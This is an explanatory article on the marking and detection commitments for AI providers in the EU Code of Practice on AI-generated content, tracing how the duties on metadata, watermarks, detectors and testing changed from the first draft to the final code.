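# Marking and detection commitments for AI providers in the first draft of the EU Code of Practice on AI-generated content

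## The legal duty and the draft written to meet it

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is a voluntary set of rules under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Companies that build generative AI can sign it to show that they mark the images, audio, video and text their products generate so that software can recognise them as artificial. Organisations that use such products can sign a second part, which covers visible labels for some published text and for deepfakes (images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic). Six independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote the code. Their first draft came out on 17 December 2025. A second draft followed in March 2026, and the final code, which companies sign today, came out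 in June 2026.

### What Article 50(2) demands

The half of the draft addressed to providers is based on Article 50(2) of the Act. Anyone who provides an AI system that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The provider's technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is ...". The provider may take account of the peculiarities of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

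Most of the difficulty lies in the requirement that solutions be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a solution as effective if it finds the provider's marks and lets people tell the system's output from other content. It is reliable if it does this accurately in ordinary conditions, and robust if it stays accurate after common alterations, such as cropping or compression, and deliberate attacks, such as attempts to strip the marks. It is interoperable if people can detect AI content regardless of which provider made it and which technique that provider chose.

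The qualifiers loosen this standard less than one might expect. The Commission treats technical feasibility as objective, so a method is feasible if current technology allows it, whatever the individual firm's resources. Providers do not have to use methods that are not yet on the market. "State of the art" means accepted good practice, which excludes experimental research, but that practice changes and providers have to keep up with it. Cost can also be considered, mainly where marking would do little to help people recognise AI content.

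In the Commission's reading, marking does not satisfy the law if nobody has the means to detect the marks. A provider may use a single marking technique if it meets all four requirements. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, held that no technique then available could do so alone, so they asked signatories for several layers: metadata, watermarks and, where necessary, stored records of outputs.

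The Act makes three exceptions:

- The system only assists with standard editing, such as correcting grammar.
- The system does not substantially alter the material the user puts in, or its meaning.
- The law authorises the system's use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

The European Commission gives many examples of the first two. Spellchecking, translation, noise reduction and blurring faces need no mark. Summaries need one, as do paraphrases that change style and meaning, speech in a particular person's voice, and the removal of a person from a photograph where that changes what the picture conveys. The exception applies to individual edits, so a tool that can both generate and sharpen pictures must mark the ones it generates but need not mark the ones it sharpens.

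A provider that breaks the duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the ceiling is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended that lower ceiling to small mid-cap enterprises, the next size up. National market surveillance authorities generally check compliance. Under the same law, however, the AI Office has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, where one company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, and also over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

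### Providers and deployers, systems and models

Article 50(2) applies to providers. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for the system and wherever it is based. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal non-professional activity. Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. In the European Commission's example of a deepfake on a private Christmas card, the provider of the image tool must mark the picture in machine-readable form, but the person who sends the card does not have to label it.

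A company can be both provider and deployer, for instance if it builds its own generator and makes deepfakes with it. A firm that retrains somebody else's system and puts the result into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. An online platform that only carries other people's content is neither provider nor deployer, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks on that content.

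Article 50 applies to AI systems. A system is a product, such as a chatbot or an image editor, built around a model, which is the trained component that turns a prompt into text or pictures. The Commission accepts that the article does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, and only encourages their developers to build marking in. A firm that sells an app running on another company's model must therefore meet the duty itself. It may rely on marking that the model's developer supplies, but it remains responsible for showing that this marking complies. Publishing a system under an open-source licence does not remove the duty, but a model released only as a component falls outside it.

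The first draft went beyond the Act on this point by including obligations for signatories that develop models. These obligations later became recommendations, which Slaughter and May (2026), a London law firm, considers a significant change.

### How the experts wrote the draft

The AI Office opened a call for participants on 4 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026). Drafting began in November, in two working groups. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the one on marking and detection, with Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess as vice-chairs. Anja Bechmann chaired the one on labelling, with Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan. They drew on 187 written submissions to a public consultation, three workshops on 17 and 18 November 2025, and expert studies the AI Office had commissioned.

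Only a month separated the workshops from the draft, and it shows. Bontcheva and colleagues themselves called the text "high-level and broad". They had wanted agreement on the structure first, they had lacked the time to work out detailed proposals on every issue, and they expected to revise the text as the technology and the comments came in. Participants and observers could send written feedback until 23 January 2026. The section for providers contained four commitments, each divided into measures:

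- **Marking:** signatories apply several layers of machine-readable marks to what their systems generate or manipulate.
- **Detection:** signatories give users and other interested parties a free way to check whether content came from their systems.
- **Quality requirements:** signatories make their marking and detection solutions effective, reliable, robust and interoperable.
- **Testing and compliance:** signatories test these solutions before release and regularly afterwards, document what they do, train staff and cooperate with the authorities.

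The chairs deliberately left definitions and exceptions to the Commission, which was preparing its guidelines at the same time. They asked for technical help on how to mark software code and how to handle very short texts, where a mark could badly damage quality or usefulness. They were also unsure whether their measures suited agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), games, virtual reality and voice assistants.

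The European Commission has since dealt with much of this by excluding some kinds of content from the duty. Source code, including the comments that form part of it, needs no mark, and neither do single words, image captions or interface labels. An agent's reasoning steps and web requests do not count as synthetic content, but any text, image, audio or video it produces for people does. Games and virtual-reality applications may leave content they generate in real time unmarked if nobody records it or passes it on, marking is not technically feasible, and the players know that AI generated it. Voice assistants have no marking rule of their own, but the exemption for real-time content might cover some of their speech.

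The substance of the guidelines is settled, but the date from which they formally apply, if it has come, is unclear. In the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the Commission approved the text but put off formal adoption until all language versions were ready. The guidelines were to apply only from formal adoption. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted when the Commission last updated it on 5 November, but it gives no date for the formal act and has no Romanian version. The guidelines are non-binding in any case, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

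### What a signature is worth

Signing the code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Bontcheva and colleagues wrote in the first draft's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law.

In its later guidelines, the Commission speaks more favourably of adherence to a code that it has assessed as adequate, calling it a "legally certain way of demonstrating compliance". When a company has signed, the authorities concentrate on whether it has carried out the code's measures, and they may treat those measures as a mitigating factor when they set a fine. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that its solutions meet the four requirements. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on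 transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), such companies may have to compare their own measures with the code's to identify gaps, and may receive more requests for information. A company that signs a section of the code must accept all the commitments in it.

This makes the code more influential than the word "voluntary" suggests, because even companies that refuse it may have to measure themselves against it. But Slaughter and May advised clients, on the day the final code came out, that adherence does not guarantee compliance with the law.

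### From the draft to the rules in force

Under the Act, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. Systems launched on or after 2 August did not get this extension. The extra four months covered only marking and detection, so providers of existing chatbots still had to make sure from 2 August that people knew they were dealing with a machine. Providers do not have to go back and mark content generated before 2 August.

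The main dates after the first draft are these:

- **5 March 2026:** the Commission published the second draft, with lighter duties for model providers, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. The European Commission took feedback on it until 30 March.
- **10 June 2026:** the Commission published the final code.
- **8 and 9 July 2026:** the Commission and then the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate, on the dates given by the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão.
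- **2 August 2026:** Article 50(2) began to apply.
- **2 December 2026:** the transition period for existing systems ended.

About 190 organisations had signed one or both sections by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), and about half of them were small, recently founded companies. On 18 November the list had 266 signatories, 103 for the provider section and 219 for the deployer section, including 56 that had signed both. The provider signatories include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Midjourney or ElevenLabs, which sell well-known image and voice generators. Some of the 103 may not be bound by Article 50(2), because developers of models and makers of marking or detection tools may also sign the provider section.

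## Marking the output with metadata, watermarks, and fingerprinting or logging

Bontcheva and colleagues asked for several layers of marks because each available technique fails in a different way. Puccetti (2026) described the trade-off for text in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the AI Office. A watermark can survive substantial editing, so an attacker can make a marked passage false or defamatory and leave the provider's mark in place. Forging a digital signature requires the provider's key, but anyone can delete the signature. Puccetti found that the methods came close to meeting each legal requirement individually, but none met all of them. None could be interoperable unless providers agreed on arrangements with each other and the authorities.

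Puccetti recommended using metadata and watermarks together for general-purpose text generators, but warned that an attacker can still delete the signature, alter the text and use the surviving watermark to incriminate the provider.

Measure 1.1 of the first draft combines signed metadata, a watermark and, where necessary, fingerprinting or logging. These three layers could refer to one another. For example, a watermark might carry the identifier of a metadata record. Specialist firms, as well as model developers, could supply the marking.

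### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, like the date and camera model in a photograph. The first draft, by Bontcheva and colleagues, required signatories to add metadata wherever the file format allowed. The metadata had to be digitally signed and record where the content came from and what the AI system had done, such as generating or editing it.

To sign a file, the provider's software computes a hash, a short string that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. It then signs the hash with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate identifying the provider. If somebody has since altered the picture or the record, the checking tool reports that the hash no longer matches the signature.

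For images, audio and video, providers have largely settled on the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), according to InfoQ (2026). A C2PA record, or manifest, contains statements about the file, a hash that ties them to the content, and a signature. A program that later edits the file can add its own manifest that refers to the earlier one, building up a history of the file. Camera manufacturers and photo editors also use the standard. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, attaches a manifest to the PNG, JPG and SVG files it produces, and any C2PA-aware tool can read it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

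A signature exposes tampering with metadata but cannot keep the metadata attached to the file. OpenAI acknowledges that metadata can disappear when people upload and download a file, and that a format change, a resize or a screenshot can break it. A platform that shrinks an uploaded photograph writes a new file, which has no metadata record unless the platform's software carries it over. Copying the old manifest would not be enough, because its hash no longer matches the smaller picture. The platform would have to sign a new manifest that refers to the old one.

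If somebody generates a picture of a flooded town and posts a screenshot of it on a social network, the screenshot is a new file without the provider's metadata. A C2PA checker finds nothing in it, just as it would find nothing in a genuine photograph from a camera that does not support the standard.

*Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) added two items to the required record: an identifier that other layers could refer to and directions to the provider's detector. In comments published in the German parliament's lobby register, Google saw little use for the directions, since any conforming C2PA tool can read C2PA metadata. The final code dropped both items. It requires signatories to record only whether AI generated or manipulated the content, to sign that information and, if the system has a clock, to time-stamp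 it. They must also keep their signing keys secret unless this is impossible, for example in software that runs on the user's own computer.

### Watermarks

A watermark is embedded in the content itself. In an image, it can consist of changes to pixel values that a viewer won't notice but a suitable detector can find. The first draft required signatories to use a watermark that was difficult to separate from the content and withstood typical processing. They had to implement it in the best way that was technically possible and economically viable.

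Providers could add a watermark at any of three stages. A developer can train a model so that its outputs carry the pattern, which matters mostly for models that others download and run. The software can also add the pattern during generation by influencing the model's choices, or a separate program can add it to the finished output. This last method works with almost any model, but whoever controls the software can easily leave it out.

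SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, is designed to persist in images through screenshots, resizing and compression. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026), OpenAI partnered with Google in May 2026 to add SynthID to its own images, which also carry C2PA metadata. Such a watermark would probably remain in the screenshot of the flooded town, because the screenshot reproduces the pixels. Anyone who doubts the picture must still find the right detector. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news media, fact-checkers and researchers had to upload an image by hand to each provider's system when the final code came out.

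### Watermarks in text

A text watermark usually lies in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can usually choose among several acceptable ones.

The "green list" scheme, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, shows how a pattern in these choices becomes detectable. Before each token, the software uses the preceding one to split the vocabulary pseudo-randomly into a favoured list and the rest. It then raises the probability of the favoured tokens a little. A detector that knows the rule can rebuild the lists, count the favoured tokens in a passage and calculate

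z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number on the favoured list, and γ is the share expected to be on it by chance. The numerator is the surplus of favoured tokens over the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. A z of 4 therefore means a surplus of four standard deviations, which unmarked text would reach about once in 30,000 cases.

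A short passage needs a higher share of favoured tokens than a long one for the detector to flag it. In this example, half the vocabulary is on the favoured list (γ = 0.5) and the threshold is z = 4. A passage of 200 tokens would contain an average of 100 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the detector needs 129, or 65%. A passage of 25 tokens would contain an average of 12.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so the detector needs 23, or 92%. A model can often choose favoured tokens two times in three without harming the text, but nine in ten is much harder because in many sentences no word on the list fits.

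Claude now uses a version of SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Ordinarily, a random number settles the model's choice between words such as "overcast" and "grey". Anthropic explains that with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. The watermark doesn't change the probabilities the model assigns to words, so the model still picks each word about as often as it otherwise would, but anyone with the key can test whether a passage fits the pattern. Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

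Short passages and passages with fixed wording are still difficult to watermark. If only one continuation is correct, as in a sum or the title of a book, there is no choice of words that could carry the watermark. Code carries a weaker watermark than prose, and a human text that Claude has only proofread may carry one too weak to detect.

All three large American developers have now adopted text watermarks, on different terms:

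- Google runs SynthID in Gemini and has released the text version as open source, according to InfoQ.
- Anthropic marks text from its current models worldwide, because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark may be unreliable in some older models when a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.
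- OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that it would reach eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Customers who build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface can use it anywhere, but only for some models and only if they switch it on.

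The first draft contained no exemption for short texts. The second exempted texts too short to watermark reliably, and the final code set the limit at 200 tokens, about 150 words. The European Commission expects that limit to fall as methods improve, but even 200 tokens may be too short for reliable watermarking. Rijo reported that in OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. It did markedly worse on mathematics.

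### Fingerprinting and logging

In the third layer, the provider keeps a record of what its system produced and compares suspicious material with that record. This adds nothing to the content, so there is no mark to remove. Under the first draft, signatories had to keep such a record "where necessary to address deficiencies" in the metadata and watermarks. Bontcheva and colleagues suggested logging (storing the output word for word) for text and fingerprinting for images.

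A fingerprint is also a kind of hash, but unlike the hash in a digital signature, it should stay nearly the same when the picture changes slightly. Suppose somebody runs the picture of the flooded town through a tool that redraws it slightly and destroys the watermark. If the provider stored a fingerprint when it generated the picture, it can compute the fingerprint of the altered copy and look for a close match.

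The draft did not prescribe a particular kind of fingerprint, but a simple example shows why matching fingerprints is difficult at scale. Suppose each fingerprint is a 64-bit code, and two codes count as a match if they differ in at most 10 bits. Two random codes differ in 32 bits on average and match only about once in 100 million comparisons. But a provider that has stored a billion pictures makes a billion comparisons for every query, so each query returns about ten false matches. Allowing only 5 differing bits reduces this to about one false match in 2,000 queries, but the search then misses more cropped or edited copies. Longer codes ease the problem but need more storage. Real pictures are harder to tell apart than random codes, since two photographs of the same bridge may have similar fingerprints.

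Logging raises a privacy problem because a chatbot's answer often reveals the question. Stored answers about illnesses, legal trouble or a journalist's sources would be sensitive even without the prompts. The first draft's measure set no privacy limits on these logs.

In the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues made fingerprinting and logging optional and restricted them to outputs. Signatories that use them must comply with data protection law and respect media freedom and the protection of journalists' sources. Users must be able to see the logging policy and control what the provider logs and how long it keeps the logs. The drafters also specified that the measure creates no general commitment to log or retain prompts. In the final code, the European Commission kept these limits and added access controls, limited retention periods and immediate deletion once a log has served its purpose.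 Signatories may not rely on fingerprinting or logging alone.

These safeguards also make logs less useful for catching deception, because a user who controls what the provider logs can presumably keep out text they intend to pass off as their own.

### Certificates, linked marks and labels

The first draft contained five further marking measures, which the drafters later weakened or removed.

| Measure | First draft | Second draft | Final code |
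|---|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate for text | Required | Encouraged | Absent |
| Linked marks in multimodal output | Required | Required as far as technically feasible | Absent |
| Preservation of existing marks | All detectable marks | Best efforts, metadata only | Best efforts, metadata only, with exceptions |
| Provenance chain | Required where technologically possible | Encouraged | Encouraged, with less detail |
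| Visible label | Available and on by default | Encouraged, at the user's discretion | Encouraged, at the user's discretion |

The certificate was meant for content that cannot hold metadata securely, such as text in a chat window. A deployer could obtain a signed copy of the output and show it as proof that a particular system had produced it. This would have helped only people who wanted to be open about using AI. Google doubted that anyone would attach a certificate to a social media post, and warned of delays and storage costs at scale. It also pointed out that C2PA had only just added a method for putting signed records into plain text, which the Unicode standards organisation and others considered unworkable.

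Under the first draft, providers would also link marks across different types of content. If an AI system produced an article with a picture, the mark in each would refer to the other, so that replacing the picture would be detectable even if the article's mark stayed intact. Google considered the feasibility of this debatable and a separate rule unnecessary, because the general requirements of reliability and robustness already covered it.

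Preserving marks matters when one system's output becomes another's input. The first draft required signatories to leave existing marks in place and to forbid their removal in the terms of use. Google objected that a provider may have good reasons to delete metadata, such as when it contains personal data or device identifiers that allow tracking. The final code permits changes to marks for legitimate processing, security audits and research. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation can replace the contractual ban. The European Commission also barred signatories from marketing or promoting tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks, a prohibition that neither draft's preservation measure had included.

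The provenance chain was to record the content's history. Signatories would have checked the marks on all content users put into their systems and recorded each later step, whether taken by a person or an AI system. The final code only encourages them to include details such as the system's name, the provider, the time and the type of edit.

The visible label was meant to help deployers meet their own duty to disclose deepfakes and certain texts. Google argued that deployers know better where and how to label what they publish, and wanted even the voluntary version removed. The drawback of making the label optional is that someone has to think of adding it, whereas a default would have labelled even a careless deployer's content.

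### One layer or several

The second draft required "at least two layers" of marks. Google replied that the Act does not require this and that one mark can satisfy the duty to use "a machine-readable format". It argued that the drafters had disregarded the Act's qualifiers on feasibility and the state of the art, treated the four quality requirements as absolute, and then inferred that only several layers could meet them. Google wanted the code to require a single layer and list the various techniques as options.

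Google also criticized an exception that would let a signatory use a single technique in future if independently verified benchmarks showed that it performed at least as well as the Act and the code required. "At least the same as what?" Google asked, since the draft did not identify the combination of techniques that would serve as the comparison.

In the recitals of the final code, the drafters still held that one technique is not enough, but only in "most cases", and particularly for content that can spread online. They did not claim that the Act requires two marks as such. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether any single mark meets all four requirements, and the evidence so far favours the drafters. Signed metadata is easy to lose, watermarks can be forged, and combining the two is technically feasible, so the limits of one technique are a weak reason to leave out the other. Google's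 point about the comparison is stronger. The final code still uses the phrase "at least the same", although the phrase could refer only to the level the law requires.

Google won some flexibility. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories can support an alternative technique with documented internal tests, which the authorities may review. A provider that prefers a single layer of marking can stay outside the code, but the European Commission says different market surveillance authorities will then assess its approach individually. Google signed the provider section despite its objections.

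The final code requires two layers, signed metadata and a watermark, for audio, images, video and "containerised" text, meaning text inside a structured file such as a PDF or Word document. The European Commission accepts one layer in two situations. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. One layer is also enough for AI systems in physical products that generate mainly instructive content in a closed environment, if technical measures keep the output there. For example, a machine that gives its operator spoken repair instructions might qualify if nobody can export the recording.

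The distinction between containerised and free-form text is unclear. The final code's glossary lists text inside an HTML file as an example of the first and text shown on a website as an example of the second, but most web pages are HTML files. A provider whose system writes web pages will have to decide whether one layer of marking is enough.

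## Detecting the marks and testing that they work

Watermarks and digital signatures are invisible to people looking at a picture, so they need a tool to read them. Measure 2.1 of the first draft required every signatory to offer such a tool free of charge, either as an interface or as a publicly available detector. Users and other interested parties would submit a picture or a passage of text and receive a confidence score for whether the signatory's system had generated or manipulated it. If the file also carried provenance information from other providers, the tool had to show all of it. A signatory that went out of business had to give its detector to the market surveillance authorities, because the content it had marked would stay in circulation.

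Bontcheva and colleagues also wanted ordinary people to understand the results. Signatories had to explain the evidence behind each result in plain terms, as far as technically feasible, make the tool accessible to people with disabilities, and provide guidance on using it.

Developers whose models other firms build on had to add forensic detection, which looks for traces that AI generation leaves in the content. It can work even after someone has removed the marks, but its record is poor. OpenAI withdrew a forensic text detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). Earlier research had also found that such tools flag non-native writers of English more often than others, because they treat predictable wording as a sign of AI. This finding does not directly apply to watermark detectors, which look for one provider's key,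 not for a style.

### Effectiveness and reliability

The first draft set a separate measure for each of the Act's four quality requirements. For effectiveness, it required solutions that inform people about the artificial origin of content, run in real time at low cost, and preserve the quality of the output. Nemecek and colleagues tested whether a watermark preserves quality, using the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark changed the output no more than a different random seed did. On programming tasks, the share of correct solutions fell by three percentage points with one model and did not measurably change with the other.

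In the final code, effectiveness means that people can access and understand the detection results. The European Commission did not quantify this and suggested that signatories might consult panels of users.

A detector's reliability can be measured by how often it reports a mark that is not there (a false positive) or misses one that is (a false negative). The first draft required signatories to demonstrate low rates of both, without defining "low", on AI-generated and human-made samples that they had not used to develop the system.

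Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 5%. A fact-checking team runs 10,000 items through it, of which 100 came from the provider's system. The detector correctly flags 95 of those 100 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of its 194 flags are wrong. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would be only about 10 false alarms, and about nine in ten flags would be right. The mix of items also matters. If half of the 10,000 had come from the provider's system, about 99% of the original detector's flags would be right.

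A provider can reduce false positives by requiring stronger evidence before its detector flags content, but the detector then misses more marked content. When Nemecek and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at 1%, their detector found only 39% of watermarked prose passages of 200 tokens, the length above which the final code requires a watermark. At 400 tokens it found 56% with one model and 59% with the other. On code it did little better than chance. They used a simple detector, so commercial systems may do better. OpenAI reported 80% for its own watermark at 200 tokens, but that figure is comparable with the 39% only if both tests used the same false-positive rate and similar texts.

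The second draft called for error rates by length and by entropy (roughly, how much freedom the model had in choosing its words), and the final code calls for them by length, size, diversity and meaning. Both still require only that the rates be low. The drafters could have fixed a maximum false-positive rate and had signatories report how much their detectors find at that rate. This would have made the results comparable without setting a single detection rate for short texts and long videos, which would be arbitrary.

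A negative result needs even more care. It does not establish that a human wrote the text, because another company's model may have written it or somebody may have removed the mark, as Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) point out in *Watermarking*. They propose that detectors report one of three results: watermark supported, not supported, or inconclusive. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, an opinion piece for Time, Ziv (2026) warned of false confidence in content that passes as genuine. Google similarly objected to a rule in the second draft that, where feasible, a fragment of the content should be enough for detection. It argued that somebody might submit an unmarked corner of a collage and wrongly conclude that the whole picture was authentic. The final code left the rule out.

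### Robustness

The legal terms "reliable" and "robust" overlap, because a watermark that disappears when somebody crops a picture could count as unreliable or as not robust. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) proposed reading reliability as detectability and robustness as resistance to attack. The final code, like the Commission's guidelines, distinguishes them by whether anyone has altered the content.

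The ordinary alterations in the first draft included cropping, mirroring, compression, screen capture, paraphrasing and changes of pitch. The European Commission added printing and scanning, playing a recording aloud and re-recording it, and filming a screen. The first draft also listed five kinds of deliberate attack, of which it defined only the last:

- Copying transfers a genuine mark to content that the provider's system did not produce.
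- Removal strips the mark and leaves the content usable.
- Regeneration recreates the content without its mark.
- Modification changes the mark or the marked content so that the mark misleads people about its origin.
- Amortisation puts the effort into one difficult step, which then makes many later attacks cheap.

Image watermarks hold up well under ordinary handling but can fail against someone determined to remove them. In *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind reported state-of-the-art detection and robustness across a wide range of transformations. In an outside test on only 20 images, *MarkNull* (2026) found that the same watermark withstood one class of attack but failed against stronger ones.

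Text watermarks are more fragile, and the reason is partly arithmetical. In SynthID-Text, the evidence from each token generally depends on that token and the four before it, so changing one token can spoil the evidence from five. Delbianco and colleagues modelled an editor who replaces a random share δ of the tokens. The share of the signal that remains is

(1 − δ)⁵

and the length of text the detector needs grows with the inverse square of that share. If the editor replaces 10% of the tokens, 59% of the signal remains and the detector needs almost three times as much text. If the editor replaces 25%, only 24% remains and it needs about 18 times as much.

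In their simulation, with 10% of the tokens replaced, the detector confirmed the watermark in 24% of marked texts of 200 tokens and 90% of those of 3,200 tokens. Results for most of the short texts were inconclusive. The simulation used a simplified watermark and artificial word probabilities, so the exact percentages will not apply to any product. Rijo reported a similar effect for OpenAI's text watermark, with detection dropping to 17% after 25% of the words changed.

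Rewriting a text damages its watermark more than swapping words does. According to the research that Nemecek and colleagues reviewed, paraphrasing by a second AI model greatly weakens the watermark, and translation removes it. In theory, an attacker who can produce rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves the quality of the text.

This is hard to reconcile with the final code, which lists paraphrasing and "translation cycles" among the typical operations that marks should withstand. Signatories have to meet this standard only as far as technically feasible, and the code applies it to all their marks together. A picture that has lost its metadata may still have its watermark, but a chatbot's reply has only the watermark, so no other mark remains if translation removes it.

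### Testing before and after release

Measure 4.2 of the first draft required signatories to test their marks and detectors in real-world conditions, before release and regularly afterwards. Where appropriate, they would bring in independent experts or use a regulatory sandbox, a trial that the authorities supervise. They also had to practise "adaptive threat modelling", working out what is likely to happen to a particular product's output and preparing for it. The maker of a voice generator, for example, might test whether its watermark survives when another AI system re-speaks the recording in a different voice. Signatories had to track how well their marks held up in circulation, adjust their detectors to keep false positives low, and act on reported faults.

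Another result from Delbianco and colleagues shows what can go wrong without such monitoring. Using only unedited text, they set a detector to wrongly reject 10% of marked texts. When they gave it texts in which 15% of the tokens had changed, it wrongly rejected between 80% and 99.8% of the marked ones, a failure that a provider testing only unedited output would miss.

The second draft kept the threat modelling. In its response, Google wanted the whole commitment removed or made optional, including the duties to document compliance, train staff and cooperate with the authorities, because it found no basis for them in the Act. The final code drops the threat modelling. It encourages signatories to update their threat assessments but does not require it, and lets them decide whether to use independent experts. They must still test before and after release, document their compliance process,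 make proportionate efforts to train staff, and give the authorities access on a reasoned request.

As long as signatories test against internal benchmarks and industry practice, they choose the sample texts, attacks and threshold themselves. Research benchmarks would not solve this problem. Nemecek and colleagues found that the available ones differ in metrics, text lengths, attacks and false-positive rates, so the same system could pass one and fail another. The researchers call for a shared test protocol, accredited auditors, and the release of matching outputs with and without the watermark. The final code requires none of these, although it provides for a task force in which signatories can work on common benchmarks. For now, a market surveillance authority reviewing a provider's internal tests has little to compare them with.

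### Finding the right detector

Someone who sees a suspicious picture usually does not know which company's system made it. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model and each mark the output with their own key, so that anyone checking a picture would have to try a hundred detectors.

Trying them all is slow, and it also multiplies the errors. If 20 detectors each have a false-positive rate of 0.1% and err independently, the chance that at least one of them flags an unmarked item is

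1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

With a hundred detectors, the chance of at least one false positive is almost 10%. Delbianco and colleagues therefore want a correction agreed in advance wherever people will act on any single positive result. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 0.1%, each of the 20 detectors would need a rate of about 0.005%, which would make it miss more marked content.

Under Measure 3.4 of the first draft, signatories that developed their own marks could work towards a shared verifier that detects the marks of several providers. They could instead put information in the output or its metadata that leads people to the right detector.

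A shared verifier still works when the metadata is gone. But it has to run every provider's test, so the false alarms add up, and providers must either entrust their detection methods to its operator or connect their own detectors. With a pointer, people need to run only one test, but if the pointer is in the metadata, it disappears with the metadata, and someone checking a screenshot has to try every detector.

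In the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues tried to get round this with a second, publicly readable watermark for images, audio and video. It would identify the provider's detection tool and the metadata record, so a person looking at the screenshot of the flooded town could have gone straight to the right detector. The drafters conceded that a public mark "cannot provide security guarantees" and exempted it from the requirement to resist attacks. They also wanted signatories to help build a shared repository of detector addresses and a common interface that people could run on their own computers to reach every provider's detector.

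Google objected that the public watermark was unproven at scale and for some types of content, such as audio. It also called the mark unnecessary because the ordinary watermark is already a backup when metadata is lost. That argument is weak, since a reader cannot check the ordinary watermark without knowing whose detector to use. Google's security concern is stronger, because attackers find closed methods harder to analyse and sharing information about detectors could expose trade secrets. Experts at an industry roundtable had already described this conflict, saying that no single solution made watermarks both hard to remove and easy to detect across systems, according to CCIA Europe's *AI Act’s Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025).

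The final code replaced the mandatory public watermark with a choice. By 2 February 2027, signatories must implement at least one of these solutions for their watermark detectors:

- a standard access method through which any checking tool can send queries to the providers' detectors and interpret the answers
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a consortium that any other signatory can join
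- another solution that achieves comparable interoperability

Open standards already exist for metadata, and signatories had to adopt them as soon as Article 50(2) applied. The choice for watermarks spares providers from building technology that may not work for their type of content, but a universal checking tool may have to support several routes at once. In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues found no shared detection interface among the providers that watermark text. The deadline falls two months after existing systems had to comply with the Act, so people may have to query one provider after another in the meantime.

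### The dispute over public detectors

Google opposed compulsory detectors. It argued that the Act requires outputs to be "detectable" but does not oblige providers to supply the tool, and that public tools help attackers. Somebody trying to remove a watermark can submit each attempt to the detector and see whether the mark is still there. A confidence score makes this easier because it also shows whether the latest attempt came closer to removing the mark. If the Code kept the requirement, Google wanted detectors to return only "Detected" or "Not Detected", and the freedom to withdraw them.

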